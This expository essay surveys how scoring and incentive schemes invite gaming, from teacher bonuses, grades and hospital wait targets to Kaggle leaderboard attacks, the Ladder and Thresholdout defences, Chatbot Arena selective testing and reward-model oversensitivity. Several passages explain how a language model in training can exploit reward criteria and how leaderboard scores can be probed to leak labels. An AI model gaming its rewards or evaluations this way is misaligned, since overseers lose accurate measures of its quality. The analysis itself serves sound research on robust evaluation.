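pay = α − (1/r) × ln[(exp(−rβx₁) + exp(−rβx₂))/2],

where x₁ and x₂ are the two scores. The result lies between the bonus for the lower score and the average of the two bonuses. It falls further below the average as the scores move apart, so it works like a softened version of paying for the lower score. The benefit of the toss comes from this penalty on imbalance, and a published rule can impose the penalty without any randomness.

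With exact tests, though, the formula would save the school only 0.002 in the example. Ederer and colleagues argue that such a contract would be complicated to describe and hard to understand, and a coin toss is easier to explain to a teacher. But confusion might not hurt the school. In field and laboratory experiments, Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (*Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, 2023) found that complex incentives led workers to put in more effort than fully rational workers would have, which improved efficiency. Still, their result concerns the amount of effort, and a teacher who misunderstands a formula meant to reward balance might not balance his work.

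### How people respond to uncertainty

The model implies that a coin toss over small sums does little to balance anyone's work between the two tasks, because people whose risk aversion fits the model are nearly indifferent to small gambles. González-Jiménez (2024) studies another reason random pay can motivate people: they overweight small probabilities and underweight medium and large ones.

This could also make people balance their work. Suppose a teacher gives the better outcome a weight of 42% and the worse one 58%, though each has a 50% chance. An extra unit of effort on the neglected subject then looks about 1.4 times as valuable to him as one on the favored subject. If λ is 1.2, he divides his effort equally, even if he has no ordinary risk aversion and the stakes are tiny. If people weigh outcomes this way, the size of the stakes would matter much less than the formula for the gap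 implies.

Bevan and Hood pointed to unannounced inspections as another way to make assessment unpredictable. *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and Jensen, 2017) reports a Danish trial that randomly assigned hospitals to announced or unannounced accreditation visits. It found no difference in how well the two groups adhered to performance indicators. The trial tested whether notice of a visit matters, not whether it helps to hide which measures will count, but it suggests that surprise alone may achieve little.

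Bevan and Hood didn't want to rely entirely on randomness. They noted that an announced inspection can prompt an organization to examine itself beforehand, and warned that if assessment is too unpredictable, managers may become fatalistic and treat their ratings as a lottery. The coin-toss model leaves out this fatalism because its teacher always knows the possible weights and their probabilities.

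### Secrecy that works without risk aversion

An exam whose topics aren't announced in advance can broaden what students learn, even if they don't mind risk. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) is about when an examiner should announce exactly what a test will cover. Ederer and colleagues point out that Lazear's model limits how many topics the examiner can test, whereas theirs lets the principal measure and reward everything.

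Suppose a course has ten topics and the exam covers two. A student gains 10 for each tested topic she has learned, and the effort of learning a topic is equivalent to a loss of 1. If the examiner announces the two topics in advance, she learns only those. If the examiner picks them at random and keeps them secret, she gains 2 on average from each topic she learns, which is more than the effort takes away, so she learns all ten.

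If learning a topic costs her 3, however, she learns nothing when the examiner keeps the exam topics secret, but still learns two when the examiner announces them. Lazear concludes that examiners should announce the exact requirements to students who find learning hard, and that vaguer standards suit more able students. He compares this to speeding, where if there are too few police officers to deter drivers everywhere, announcing their locations at least slows traffic there.

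The random exam works because it raises the average reward for each of eight topics from 0 to 2. In the coin-toss model, the school could have published the average weights instead, and the toss helped only because the teacher disliked the uncertainty it added.

Firms may also keep contracts opaque for reasons unrelated to gaming. *Opaque Contracts* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2023) gives the example of a firm with two equally large divisions, where a dollar of bonus costs the firm four times as much in one as in the other. If the firm announces a separate bonus for each division, its best payoff is about 0.58. It can instead tell everyone, truthfully, that half of those who meet their targets will receive 0.25 and half will receive 2, and then pay the smaller bonus to everyone in the expensive division. All employees work equally hard because they expect the same gamble, and the firm's payoff rises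 to about 0.60.

This works only as long as employees don't work out that their division determines their bonus. Risk aversion also has a different effect here. In the coin-toss model, greater risk aversion makes opacity more attractive as long as the cost of errors in the tests stays the same. Here, Haupt and Hitzig showed that the benefit of opacity falls to zero as employees become extremely risk-averse, because uncertainty about pay makes the scheme more expensive without redirecting their work.

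### What carries over to a learner that averages

Even a risk-averse teacher will drop his harder subject if the school tosses the coin too often. Suppose the school divides his yearly bonus into n equal parts and tosses a coin separately for each. The risks partly cancel, and the gap between his efforts on the two subjects becomes n × ln λ/(rβ). In the worked example, five tosses a year would be enough to make him drop the harder subject again.

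Training a language model can involve many thousands of such draws, and its usual objective is expected reward, which includes no risk aversion in the first place. If a scorer judges each response on one of two criteria, chosen by a fair coin, then

E[reward] = ½ × (first score) + ½ × (second score).

For a risk-neutral agent, a coin toss that decides which of two tasks is paid is the same as published equal weights. Ederer and colleagues find that such an agent does only the task that takes less effort. If a model can gain more on average by raising one score and neglecting the other, choosing the criterion at random won't stop it from doing so.

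The result changes if the objective is not linear in the scores. For example, with three criteria, a lopsided response might score 1, 0 and 0 while a balanced one scores 0.3 on each. The lopsided response has the higher average, 0.33 against 0.30. But the softened-minimum formula, applied to all three scores with r = 2, β = 1 and α = 0, gives the lopsided response 0.17 and the balanced one 0.30. An engineer can program this formula directly without explaining it to the model, so the main argument for preferring a coin toss no longer applies.

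Scoring on one random criterion can also have a different effect from scoring on the average of all the criteria, depending on how the algorithm turns rewards into updates. GRPO divides each response's advantage by the spread of scores in its group. Suppose a group has equal numbers of lopsided and balanced responses, and the scorer randomly draws one of three criteria for the whole group. If it draws the first, the lopsided responses get an advantage of +1 and the balanced ones −1. With either of the other two, the signs are reversed. Over many draws, the balanced responses average +1/3 and the lopsided ones −1/3. If the scorer had averaged the three criteria before the advantages were computed, the lopsided responses would have received +1 every time.

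This does not reliably prevent gaming, because dividing by the spread removes the size of each difference and leaves something like a majority vote among the criteria. An exploit that scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0 would beat an honest response that scores 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9 in two draws out of three. The exploit's average advantage would be +1/3, although the honest response is far better overall.

Lazear's argument doesn't require risk aversion, so it carries over more directly. If checking every response on ten criteria is too expensive, an engineer can check each one on two chosen at random, and all ten will still affect the average reward. Checking the same two every time would leave the other eight unrewarded. The choice has to be independent of anything the model can observe before it responds. If a prompt reveals which criteria will be checked, the model can learn to satisfy those and neglect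 the rest.

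## Pass marks, letter grades and uncertain cutoffs

Instead of tossing a coin to decide which of two tests counts, a school can keep the same test and change how it turns scores into results. For example, it can report letter grades rather than exact scores, or pass everyone above a certain mark. Such coarse rewards sometimes make people work harder than exact scores would, but they also give anyone just short of a boundary a strong reason to game the score.

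### Why letter grades can motivate more than exact scores

*Grading exams* (Dubey and Geanakoplos, 2010) studies students who care mainly about their rank in the class. Suppose Ann, a strong student, scores in the 80s if she coasts and in the 90s if she works. Ben, a weak student, scores in the 60s if he coasts and in the 70s if he works. Each student gets 10 for ranking above the other, −10 for ranking below and 0 for a tie, and loses 4 by working. If the school publishes exact scores, Ann comes first whatever either of them does, so neither works.

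Now suppose the school reports an A for 95 or more, a B for 70 to 94 and a C for anything lower. If Ben works, he gets a B instead of a C. That ties him with Ann whenever she coasts and half the time when she works, since only half of her scores in the 90s reach 95. He therefore works either way, because he ends up with −4 instead of −10 if she coasts and −9 instead of −10 if she works. Ann then works too, because working gives her 1 on average (half of 10, minus 4), while coasting gives her only a tie, worth 0.

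The A has to be hard to get. If 90 were enough, Ann could guarantee herself an A by working, and Ben would give up whenever he expected her to work. Dubey and Geanakoplos proved that when abilities differ widely, the best scheme with fixed score boundaries is always coarse and awards fewer A's than there are top students. When students are equally able, coarse grades can still help, depending on how work shifts the distribution of scores.

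Ogaku (2015), in *Incentives and information order with applications*, points out that the result for unequal students assumes that effort can't change their order. Ogaku considers a student who wants to impress employers and doesn't know her own ability. Exact scores motivate this student most if employers think better of her the higher she scores and if, at every level of effort, higher scores are stronger evidence of extra work.

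Ogaku also shows what can happen when the second condition fails. A student who coasts scores 0, 1 or 5 with equal probability, and this score is her true ability. Working turns half of the zeros into ones and changes nothing else. Employers value her at her expected ability, given what they see. If the school reports exact scores, working raises that valuation by at most 1/6 on average. If it reports only whether she passed, by scoring 1 or 5, the average gain is at least 2/5, because a student lifted from 0 to 1 looks the same as one who scored 5. So if she needs a gain between 1/6 and 2/5 to make working worthwhile, pass-or-fail reporting motivates her to work and exact scores don't. But if working also turned half of the ones into fives, exact scores would motivate her more.

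The school needs the coarse report only because it doesn't control what employers pay. Ogaku notes that if the school controlled pay, it could keep the exact scores and give the same reward for a 1 and a 5.

### Ratings for sellers who dress up their results

Online marketplaces have a similar problem because they choose what buyers see but not what they pay. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (Saeedi and Shourideh, 2026) models a risk-neutral seller whose effort affects a score that only the platform sees. The platform commits to a rule for turning scores into public ratings, and buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth given its rating. A higher score can never lower the seller's expected price.

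If effort makes higher scores more likely throughout the range, exact ratings motivate the agent to work hardest. Merging scores into one grade averages the prices buyers would have paid for each score, which can only make the agent's reward vary less with the score.

Coarse ratings motivate more effort than exact ones when effort changes the spread of results. A seller who experiments will have more failures as well as more successes, and merging the lowest scores removes the penalty that exact ratings impose for the failures. In one example, where effort raises the average score and its standard deviation equally, effort is highest when the platform merges the bottom 56% of scores. Careful maintenance, by contrast, makes results more consistent, so the platform should merge the highest scores, which effort doesn't make more likely.

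Saeedi and Shourideh then let the seller engage in window dressing, such as paying for positive reviews, which raises her score but not the value of her product. Merging scores can now help even if both real effort and window dressing make higher scores more likely across the whole range. Whether it helps depends on how much each score reveals about window dressing compared with real effort. If this comparison only rises or only falls as scores increase, the rating that maximizes welfare merges the scores at one end of the range and reveals the rest.

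Whether the platform should merge the top or bottom scores depends on how window dressing and real effort affect the score. Suppose window dressing is the easier way to raise the average score. For many common distributions, the platform should merge the top scores if window dressing also adds more to the spread, relative to the average, than real effort does. Otherwise it should merge the bottom ones. The platform can't reduce the reward for every point, as an employer can by offering a smaller bonus, but it can remove the reward in the range where scores mostly reflect manipulation. This fails if both activities affect the score only through a single total, because no rating can then separate them, just as a smaller bonus couldn't change the teacher's mix of teaching and coaching.

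These results require the platform to know a lot about how sellers produce their scores. They also don't imply that existing coarse ratings exist to prevent gaming. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) shows that pass-or-fail certificates can inform the public better than exact ones, because candidates of middling quality are more willing to apply.

An imprecise measure can also benefit the agent at the principal's expense. Mahzoon, Shourideh and Zetlin-Jones (2023), in *Indicator Choice in Pay-for-Performance*, consider an agent who chooses the measure that will determine her pay. Say she always succeeds if she works and succeeds half the time if she doesn't. Working costs her 0.1, and a success is worth 1 to the principal. If he sees the results exactly, he can get her to work by paying 0.2 for a success, which leaves her with 0.1 and him with 0.8. If she instead picks a measure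 that also reports 60% of failures as successes, he has to pay 0.5 for each reported success, which leaves her with 0.4 and him with 0.5.

### What people do near a cutoff

Manufacturers' sales peak at the end of the fiscal year and are lowest just after a new one begins, which fits Holmström's example of a salesperson who times her sales to suit a target. The totals alone can't show whether staff shifted the timing of sales or just worked harder near the deadline. *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) examines individual deals at a large software company where the commission rate rose as a salesperson sold more. Salespeople gave much bigger discounts in quarters when closing a deal helped their own pay, which cost the company 6% to 8% of its revenue.

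English hospitals face a much sharper cutoff. Since 2004 the government has wanted nearly all emergency patients to leave the department within four hours, whether they go home, to a ward or to another hospital. The required share was 98% at first and 95% from late 2010. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid $300 for each patient over the limit, about twice what it earned from an average emergency patient.

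Bobrovitz, Lasserson and Briggs (2017), in *Who breaches the four-hour emergency department wait time target?*, analyzed 374,459 visits to one Oxford hospital. A quarter of the patients stayed longer than 3 hours 49 minutes, but only 9.2% stayed past the four-hour limit, so about 16% left in the last 11 minutes before it. That is nearly three times the rate of the preceding 50 minutes. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found a similar spike in departures in 24.7 million visits across England. Only 1.3% as many patients left in the 20 minutes after the limit as in the hour before it.

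Staff seem to have produced most of this spike by actually moving patients sooner, since Gruber and colleagues estimate that hospitals misrecorded fewer than 1% of times. When staff moved a patient out before the limit instead of after it, the patient left 59 minutes sooner on average. Some of this was gaming, with doctors apparently using the wards as a place to hold patients. Among patients who left in the final hour, the share admitted to a ward rose by 4.6 percentage points, and the extra admissions involved little further treatment.

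Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14% in the same group. The reductions were largest for the diagnoses where waits fell most, and they didn't depend on how many extra patients were admitted, so faster care is the likely cause. These estimates come from comparing the actual figures with a smooth curve fitted to waits far from the limit, and they rely on the assumption that staff didn't pick healthier patients to move. Gruber and colleagues found that the patients moved had, if anything, slightly worse medical histories, which would make the true benefit larger. A cutoff can apparently prompt both useful effort and gaming near the limit.

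A flatter rule would reward each minute saved equally. *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?* describes a 2019 review that proposed average waiting time as one of several new standards. Under an average, moving a patient from 245 minutes to 239 would count only as six minutes saved, so a hospital would gain little from a placeholder admission. Staff would still have a reason to hurry after a patient had waited four hours, but they would lose the extra pressure to avoid long waits that the limit now creates.

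### Drawing the pass mark at random

A school can also remove the sudden jump in reward at the pass mark by making the mark uncertain. Suppose each student gains 10 units of utility from passing an exam and loses 1 for each faked point. With a fixed pass mark of 60, everyone whose true score is between 50 and 60 cheats, because they lose less by faking the missing points than they gain by passing.

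If the school instead picks the pass mark at random between 40 and 80, with every value equally likely, and students know only the range, each faked point raises the chance of passing by 1/40. A student gains 0.25 on average from each faked point but loses 1 by faking it, so nobody cheats.

To stop the cheating, the range has to be wider than 10 points, the number of faked points that a pass is worth. If the mark lies between 56 and 64, each faked point within the range is worth 1.25 faked points, so anyone who starts faking continues until she reaches 64 and is certain to pass. This is worthwhile for everyone with a true score between 54 and 64. The range therefore has the same effect as a fixed mark of 64, and just as many students cheat as before.

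The drawback is that some students get the wrong verdict. The table assumes that 100 students have true scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that those with true scores above 60 deserve to pass.

| Pass mark | True scores of students who cheat | Total points faked | Undeserved passes | Undeserved fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 60 | 50–60 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Fixed at 70 | 60–70 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
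| Random, 56–64 | 54–64 | 50 | 6 | 0 |
| Random, 54–66 | Nobody | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Random, 40–80 | Nobody | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The 40-point range produces as many wrong verdicts as the fixed mark of 60, and half of them now affect students who deserved to pass. The 12-point range also stops the cheating but produces only three wrong verdicts.

A fixed mark of 70 makes no mistakes, but only because ten deserving students fake their way up to it. In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), Braverman and Garg define a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus what qualified people spend on manipulation, so this faking counts as a loss. They show that maximizing efficiency requires randomized rules, and that in many natural cases the best rule leaves nobody with a reason to manipulate. In the table, the 12-point range beats the fixed mark of 70 as long as a wrong verdict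 does less harm than about 17 faked points.

The fixed mark of 70 also relies on everyone finding it equally easy to cheat. If faking a point is four times as hard for half the students, they will fake at most 2.5 points, and many of them who deserve to pass will fail. Every fixed mark then gives at least 3.75 wrong verdicts on average. The 12-point range still gives three, and those errors don't depend on who is better at cheating.

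A random pass mark is hard to sustain, though. If nobody has cheated, the examiner can see exactly who deserves to pass and will be tempted to use 60 after all. Students who expect this will cheat again. Braverman and Garg recognized this instability and found that making the measurement itself noisier can sometimes improve outcomes.

In the exam, the school could use a test whose random error is spread evenly between −6 and +6, and pass everyone who scores above 60. Each student then has the same chance of passing as with the 12-point range. The examiner has no reason to change the mark, because anyone who scores above 60 is more likely than not to deserve a pass.

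Having several chances to pass can also make cheating worthwhile again. Suppose a student with a true score of 54 sends the same record to two schools, each of which draws its own pass mark from the 12-point range. If she needs only one acceptance, her first faked point is worth about 1.6, which is more than she loses by faking it.

The range should be no wider than necessary, because widening it also discourages honest work. Suppose each student can gain three more points by studying, with each point taking effort equivalent to 0.5. With the 12-point range, a point is worth 0.83, which is enough to make most students within the range study but not enough to make them cheat. With the 40-point range, a point is worth 0.25, and they neither study nor cheat. If cheating were easier than learning, any range wide enough to prevent cheating would also prevent learning.

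If the prize can be divided, the school could replace the random pass mark with a payment that rises linearly from nothing at 54 to the full 10 at 66. A risk-neutral student would have the same incentives under either scheme. This works for a bonus but not for a medical license, which can't be divided.

### Giving a manipulable score less weight

Lenders and admissions offices often use a score to estimate something about a person, but some people are better than others at inflating their scores. If everyone inflated them equally, the decision-maker could subtract the inflation. Frankel and Kartik (2022), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show why a decision-maker who can't do this should commit to giving the score less weight than seems justified.

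Let η be the person's natural score, which the decision-maker wants to know, and γ his ability to game it. If she bases her estimate on the observed score x with weight β, he reports

x = η + βγ.

A larger weight makes gaming more worthwhile, so it also makes the score less informative. If η and γ are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, her average squared error, after she corrects for the average amount of gaming, is

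(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The error is 1 both when she ignores the score (β = 0) and when she takes it at face value (β = 1). If she can't commit, she will use whatever weight best fits the scores people are sending her. That weight is

β = 1/(1 + β²),

or about 0.68, and her error is about 0.32. If she can commit in advance, she does best with a weight of about 0.59, which reduces the error to 0.29. At that weight, the scores that come in would justify relying on them more, and she has to resist doing so.

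Adding noise to the scores would also lower the weight she uses, but it isn't a good substitute here. Noise with a variance of about 0.35 lowers the weight to 0.59 without any commitment. People game their scores less, but her error rises to 0.41, which is worse than if she had done nothing. Her rule has no sharp cutoff for the noise to smooth out, and she loses more information about people's natural scores from the noise than she gains from the reduced gaming. The noise could still be worthwhile if gaming wastes enough effort.

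## Competition leaderboards that report rounded scores

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Competitors receive test examples without the correct labels and submit a label for each, and they can do this hundreds of times. The site scores every submission on the same part of the test set and shows the result on a public leaderboard. It keeps the rest for a private leaderboard, which decides the prizes after the competition closes.

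Each public score depends partly on luck. On 4,000 yes-or-no labels, a classifier whose true accuracy is 80% will typically score between 79.4% and 80.6%. A competitor who keeps every change that raises her score will keep some that helped only by chance on those labels. This is adaptive overfitting, and it can happen without intent to cheat. Kaggle tries to prevent it mainly by limiting how often people can submit, and to some extent by rounding scores.

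### How random answers climb a leaderboard

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the task. The competitor submits k random lists of labels, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote.

With 4,000 public labels, the lists she keeps are right on about 50.6% of them on average. Their mistakes are largely independent, so after 1,000 submissions a majority vote of the kept lists would be right on about 61% of the public labels. It would still be right on only half of all other labels, because the scores never depended on them. The false gain grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of public labels.

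Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of them public. With scores rounded to five decimal places, as on Kaggle, the leaderboard quickly became inaccurate. Rounding to the nearest 0.016 didn't prevent this, because the attacker only needs to know whether each list did better than chance, and can still mostly tell from the rounded scores. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 would give almost every random list the same score, but it would also hide most of the progress that honest competitors make.

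Rounding helps more when a single score can carry a lot of information. Under log loss, competitors submit probabilities, and each example adds −ln p to their total loss, where p is the probability they gave to the correct label. A competitor can choose her probabilities so that one unknown label changes her total by 1 unit, another by 2, another by 4 and so on. Every combination of those labels then produces a different score. If there are 4,000 examples and the site allows probabilities as extreme as 10⁻¹⁵, she can read about ten labels from one submission when scores have five decimal places, but at most one when they have two. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017), a paper on exploiting reported scores, recommends evaluating competitors only on examples that never contributed to a reported score. Kaggle's private leaderboard does this, but it can't keep the public leaderboard accurate.

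### Releasing only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's own algorithm, the Ladder, gives a team a new score only when it clearly beats the team's previous best. The organizer first chooses a margin η. For each submission, the algorithm computes the error rate on the public labels. If this is lower than the team's best displayed error by more than η, the team sees the new error, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it sees the old one again. For example, with a margin of 0.01:

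| Submission | Actual error on public labels | Error the team sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.243 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.236 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.251 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.228 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.224 | 0.23 |

The second submission was slightly better than the first and the third was worse, but the team can't tell them apart. It therefore can't build on small differences that may be due to luck.

With this margin, the displayed error can improve at most about 100 times, however many submissions the team makes. This limits the number of different sequences of feedback the team could receive, and so the number of different classifiers it could end up submitting in response. For N classifiers chosen in advance, the largest gap between public and true error is roughly √(log N/n). Counting the possible sequences gives a value of log N of about log(k/η)/η, so the Ladder's error, ignoring constants, is at most

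η + √(log(k/η)/(ηn)).

The first term is the precision the organizer gives up, and the second is the luck competitors can still exploit. A larger margin increases the first and reduces the second. With the best choice of margin, the displayed best score differs from the true error of the best submission so far by at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). The Ladder doesn't try to give an accurate score for every submission.

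With full-precision scores, the error can grow as √(k/n) for k submissions and n labels. Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies this by 10 but raises the Ladder's error bound by only about 13% when there are 4,000 labels. Halving the Ladder's bound, however, takes roughly eight times as many labels, whereas halving ordinary sampling error takes four times as many.

Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets the margin automatically, to the estimated standard error of the difference between the new submission's score and the previous best. If two classifiers disagree on 5% of 4,000 examples, the new one has to get about 14 more right. This version rounds only to the nearest 1/n, which leaves a simple error rate unchanged, so its protection comes entirely from withholding the scores of submissions that don't clear the margin.

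The Ladder mechanism worked well against the attack, even after Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to it. Of 1,000 random lists, only seven or eight on average would beat every earlier one, and the required margin reduces this number further. This leaves the attacker few lists to combine, and the displayed score is no more biased than the luckiest random list's score.

They also reran a Kaggle competition on photo quality, with 200 teams, 1,785 usable submissions and 3,600 public test examples. The Ladder's rankings were very close to Kaggle's. In the private top ten, the teams in sixth and eighth place swapped, and in the public top ten, the teams in fifth through seventh place changed order. None of these differences was statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in this competition, so the test shows that withholding scores did little harm but doesn't show that it was needed.

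The guarantee also assumes that each team has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), if a competitor has M accounts, the organizer needs about M times as many test examples for the same accuracy.

### How noise protects a test set

Requiring researchers to commit to their analysis in advance can also prevent adaptive overfitting. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) calls this too restrictive for most modern data analysis and suggests controlling what researchers learn from the held-out data instead. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents an algorithm for this called Thresholdout.

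A researcher has full access to a training set but can query a separate holdout set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. If she asks for a classifier's accuracy, Thresholdout computes it on both sets and compares the difference with a threshold plus random noise. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, she gets the training accuracy, which she could have computed herself. If it is above, she gets the holdout accuracy plus more noise. Thresholdout stops answering queries after it has given a fixed number of these holdout answers.

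The threshold needs noise because a competitor could otherwise locate the holdout accuracy by trying classifiers close to the boundary. Without the budget, she could ask the same question many times and average out the noise in the answers, as a learner with enough samples averages out noise in its reward.

The amount of noise comes from differential privacy, a standard for protecting confidential records. A procedure is differentially private if changing any one record changes the probability of any result by at most a small factor. With 10,000 records, changing one record changes an accuracy by at most 0.0001. If the algorithm adds noise from a Laplace distribution (a symmetric distribution with exponential tails) of scale 0.01, changing one record makes any given answer at most about 1% more or less likely.

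This limits overfitting because swapping one holdout record for a fresh one from the same population hardly changes the answers the researcher gets or the classifier she builds from them. On average, the classifier therefore can't do much better on the original record than on the fresh one. This is true of every record, so the classifier's holdout accuracy stays close to its true accuracy. The protection weakens with each noisy answer, which is why the algorithm has a budget. Confirming that a classifier didn't overfit reveals so little about the holdout set that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the set's size.

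Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data with nothing to learn. Each of the 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples had a random label and 10,000 random attributes. A simulated analyst selected attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training-set correlations into a classifier. With an ordinary holdout set, the classifier's reported accuracy was over 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was correct to within about 4 percentage points, the threshold the researchers had chosen. In another experiment, where 20 of the attributes carried a weak signal, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

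These experiments used less noise than the proof requires, and the proven guarantee requires a lot of data. If a researcher asks 1,000 questions and only one reveals overfitting, Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires about 14 million holdout records to keep every answer within 5 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence.

Noise can also strengthen the Ladder. Hardt (2017) points out in *Climbing a shaky ladder* that a competitor who already knows some labels can get around the margin. The competitor first gets those labels wrong on purpose, then corrects a few with each submission, so the score keeps improving enough for the Ladder to release it. Each released score also reveals how the competitor's random guesses did on the other labels.

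Hardt proved that if an algorithm's released scores stay close to the exact ones, its guaranteed error can't shrink faster than n^(−1/3) as the test set grows. Adding noise to both the comparison and the released score improves the rate to n^(−0.4). In his simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n mostly neutralized the majority-vote attack. That standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points with a million labels but 4.7 with 4,000, which would make it hard to compare the leading entries.

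### Overfitting is rarer in practice

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited Kaggle's competitions as clear evidence that reusing a test set leads to overfitting. Larger studies have mostly not confirmed this.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used heavily for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of models barely changed. The best CIFAR-10 model fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. If repeated use of the original test sets had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most past results to learn from. Recht and colleagues concluded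 that the new images were probably slightly harder.

Kaggle allows a cleaner comparison because it usually splits each test set at random, so the public and private parts should be equally hard. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examined 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Even among the top tenth of submissions, any overfitting typically changed accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. Most of the exceptions had very small test sets or a split that wasn't random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples, and question whether limiting test-set reuse makes results more reliable.

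One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that people who use the test set only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their best one are in effect running the Ladder on themselves. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) gives another, which is that overfitting is harder when each example has many possible labels.

Recent studies of hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model trains, found similar results. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overtuning in about 60% of searches, meaning that the final setting did at least as well on new data as every setting that had led earlier. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks and chose the best of 30 settings on either a separate validation set or the test set. Choosing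 on the test set inflated scores slightly but hardly changed the rankings, as long as every model was tuned the same way. Comparing a model tuned on the test set with one that wasn't is still unfair, and they cite a model that reached the top ranks of several leaderboards after being deliberately tuned on the test set.

This evidence is reassuring about researchers who make a limited number of sensible changes, but less so about people who deliberately search for flaws or training algorithms that respond to many thousands of scores from the same set of examples.

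### Gaming that survives a fresh test set

The gap between a reported score and true quality has two parts:

(reported score − average score on all examples of this kind) + (average score on all examples of this kind − true quality).

The Ladder and Thresholdout limit overfitting to the test set, but they don't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients on a different machine, and a classifier learns to recognize the machine instead of the disease. It will do well on every new sample from that hospital, so Thresholdout would correctly confirm its accuracy and the Ladder would correctly move it up the leaderboard.

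Language-model leaderboards have both problems. On Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two anonymous models' responses to their prompt, and the site turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 2 million of these comparisons and found that the site let a few companies test many models privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

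Some of the benefit from testing many variants is luck. If all 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. Picking the highest-scoring of many sampled responses creates a similar bias. A Ladder-style margin could reduce this bias if the site also applied it to private tests. But some variants may actually appeal more to voters, and rounding and noise can't remove that advantage. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, including those from private tests, and limiting the number of variants a company can test at once, for example to three.

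Companies can also train their models on the Arena's prompts and votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. They interpret such gains as a sign that models are fitting the Arena rather than improving in general. If so, collecting more votes would measure how well models fit the Arena more precisely, but not their general ability, and reasonable rounding would not hide a 26-percentage-point difference.

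A model may also have seen a benchmark's questions, or very similar ones, in the web pages it trained on. The Ladder can't prevent this, because it limits only what competitors learn from their scores. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, compares such a model to a weaker student who has prepared better for the exam. It recommends training every model on the same task-specific data before testing, so that all are equally prepared.

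## Rounding a reward model's scores

Many of the small differences between leaderboard scores are luck, and fresh test data would remove them. Small differences between a reward model's scores can persist on fresh prompts, because the reward model may consistently give higher scores for a certain tone, length or phrase that doesn't improve the response. A language model trained on these scores can learn to exploit that bias.

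A verifier often gives several responses the same score, but a reward model almost never does, because its scores can take any value. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward model oversensitive when it gives different scores to equally good responses. The paper proposes grouping close scores and giving every response in a group the same reward.

### Good at ranking, bad at recognizing ties

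Engineers usually judge a reward model by how often it gives the better of two responses the higher score. The best reward models agree with human choices 94% of the time on the RewardBench benchmark and 84% on its successor, RewardBench 2. These tests mostly assume that one response is better, so they are of little use for judging how a model handles ties. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore use two measures.

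Let u(a) be the true quality of response a, in whole numbers, so that different responses can be equally good. Let r(a) be its score, and let ε be a tolerance, the largest gap that still counts as a tie. Then

discriminative ability = probability that r(a) > r(b) + ε, given that u(a) > u(b),

specificity = probability that |r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given that u(a) = u(b).

Oversensitivity is 1 minus specificity.

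Their example is a prompt asking for the name of a 2019 Wimbledon winner. Six of the eight answers they scored are correct and should earn the same reward. The table shows seven of the eight, with scores from Skywork V1, a leading reward model.

| Answer | Title won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Men's singles | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Women's doubles | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Women's doubles | −8.2 |
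| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Men's doubles | −15.4 |
| Jack Sock | None | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | Men's doubles | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | None | −21.9 |

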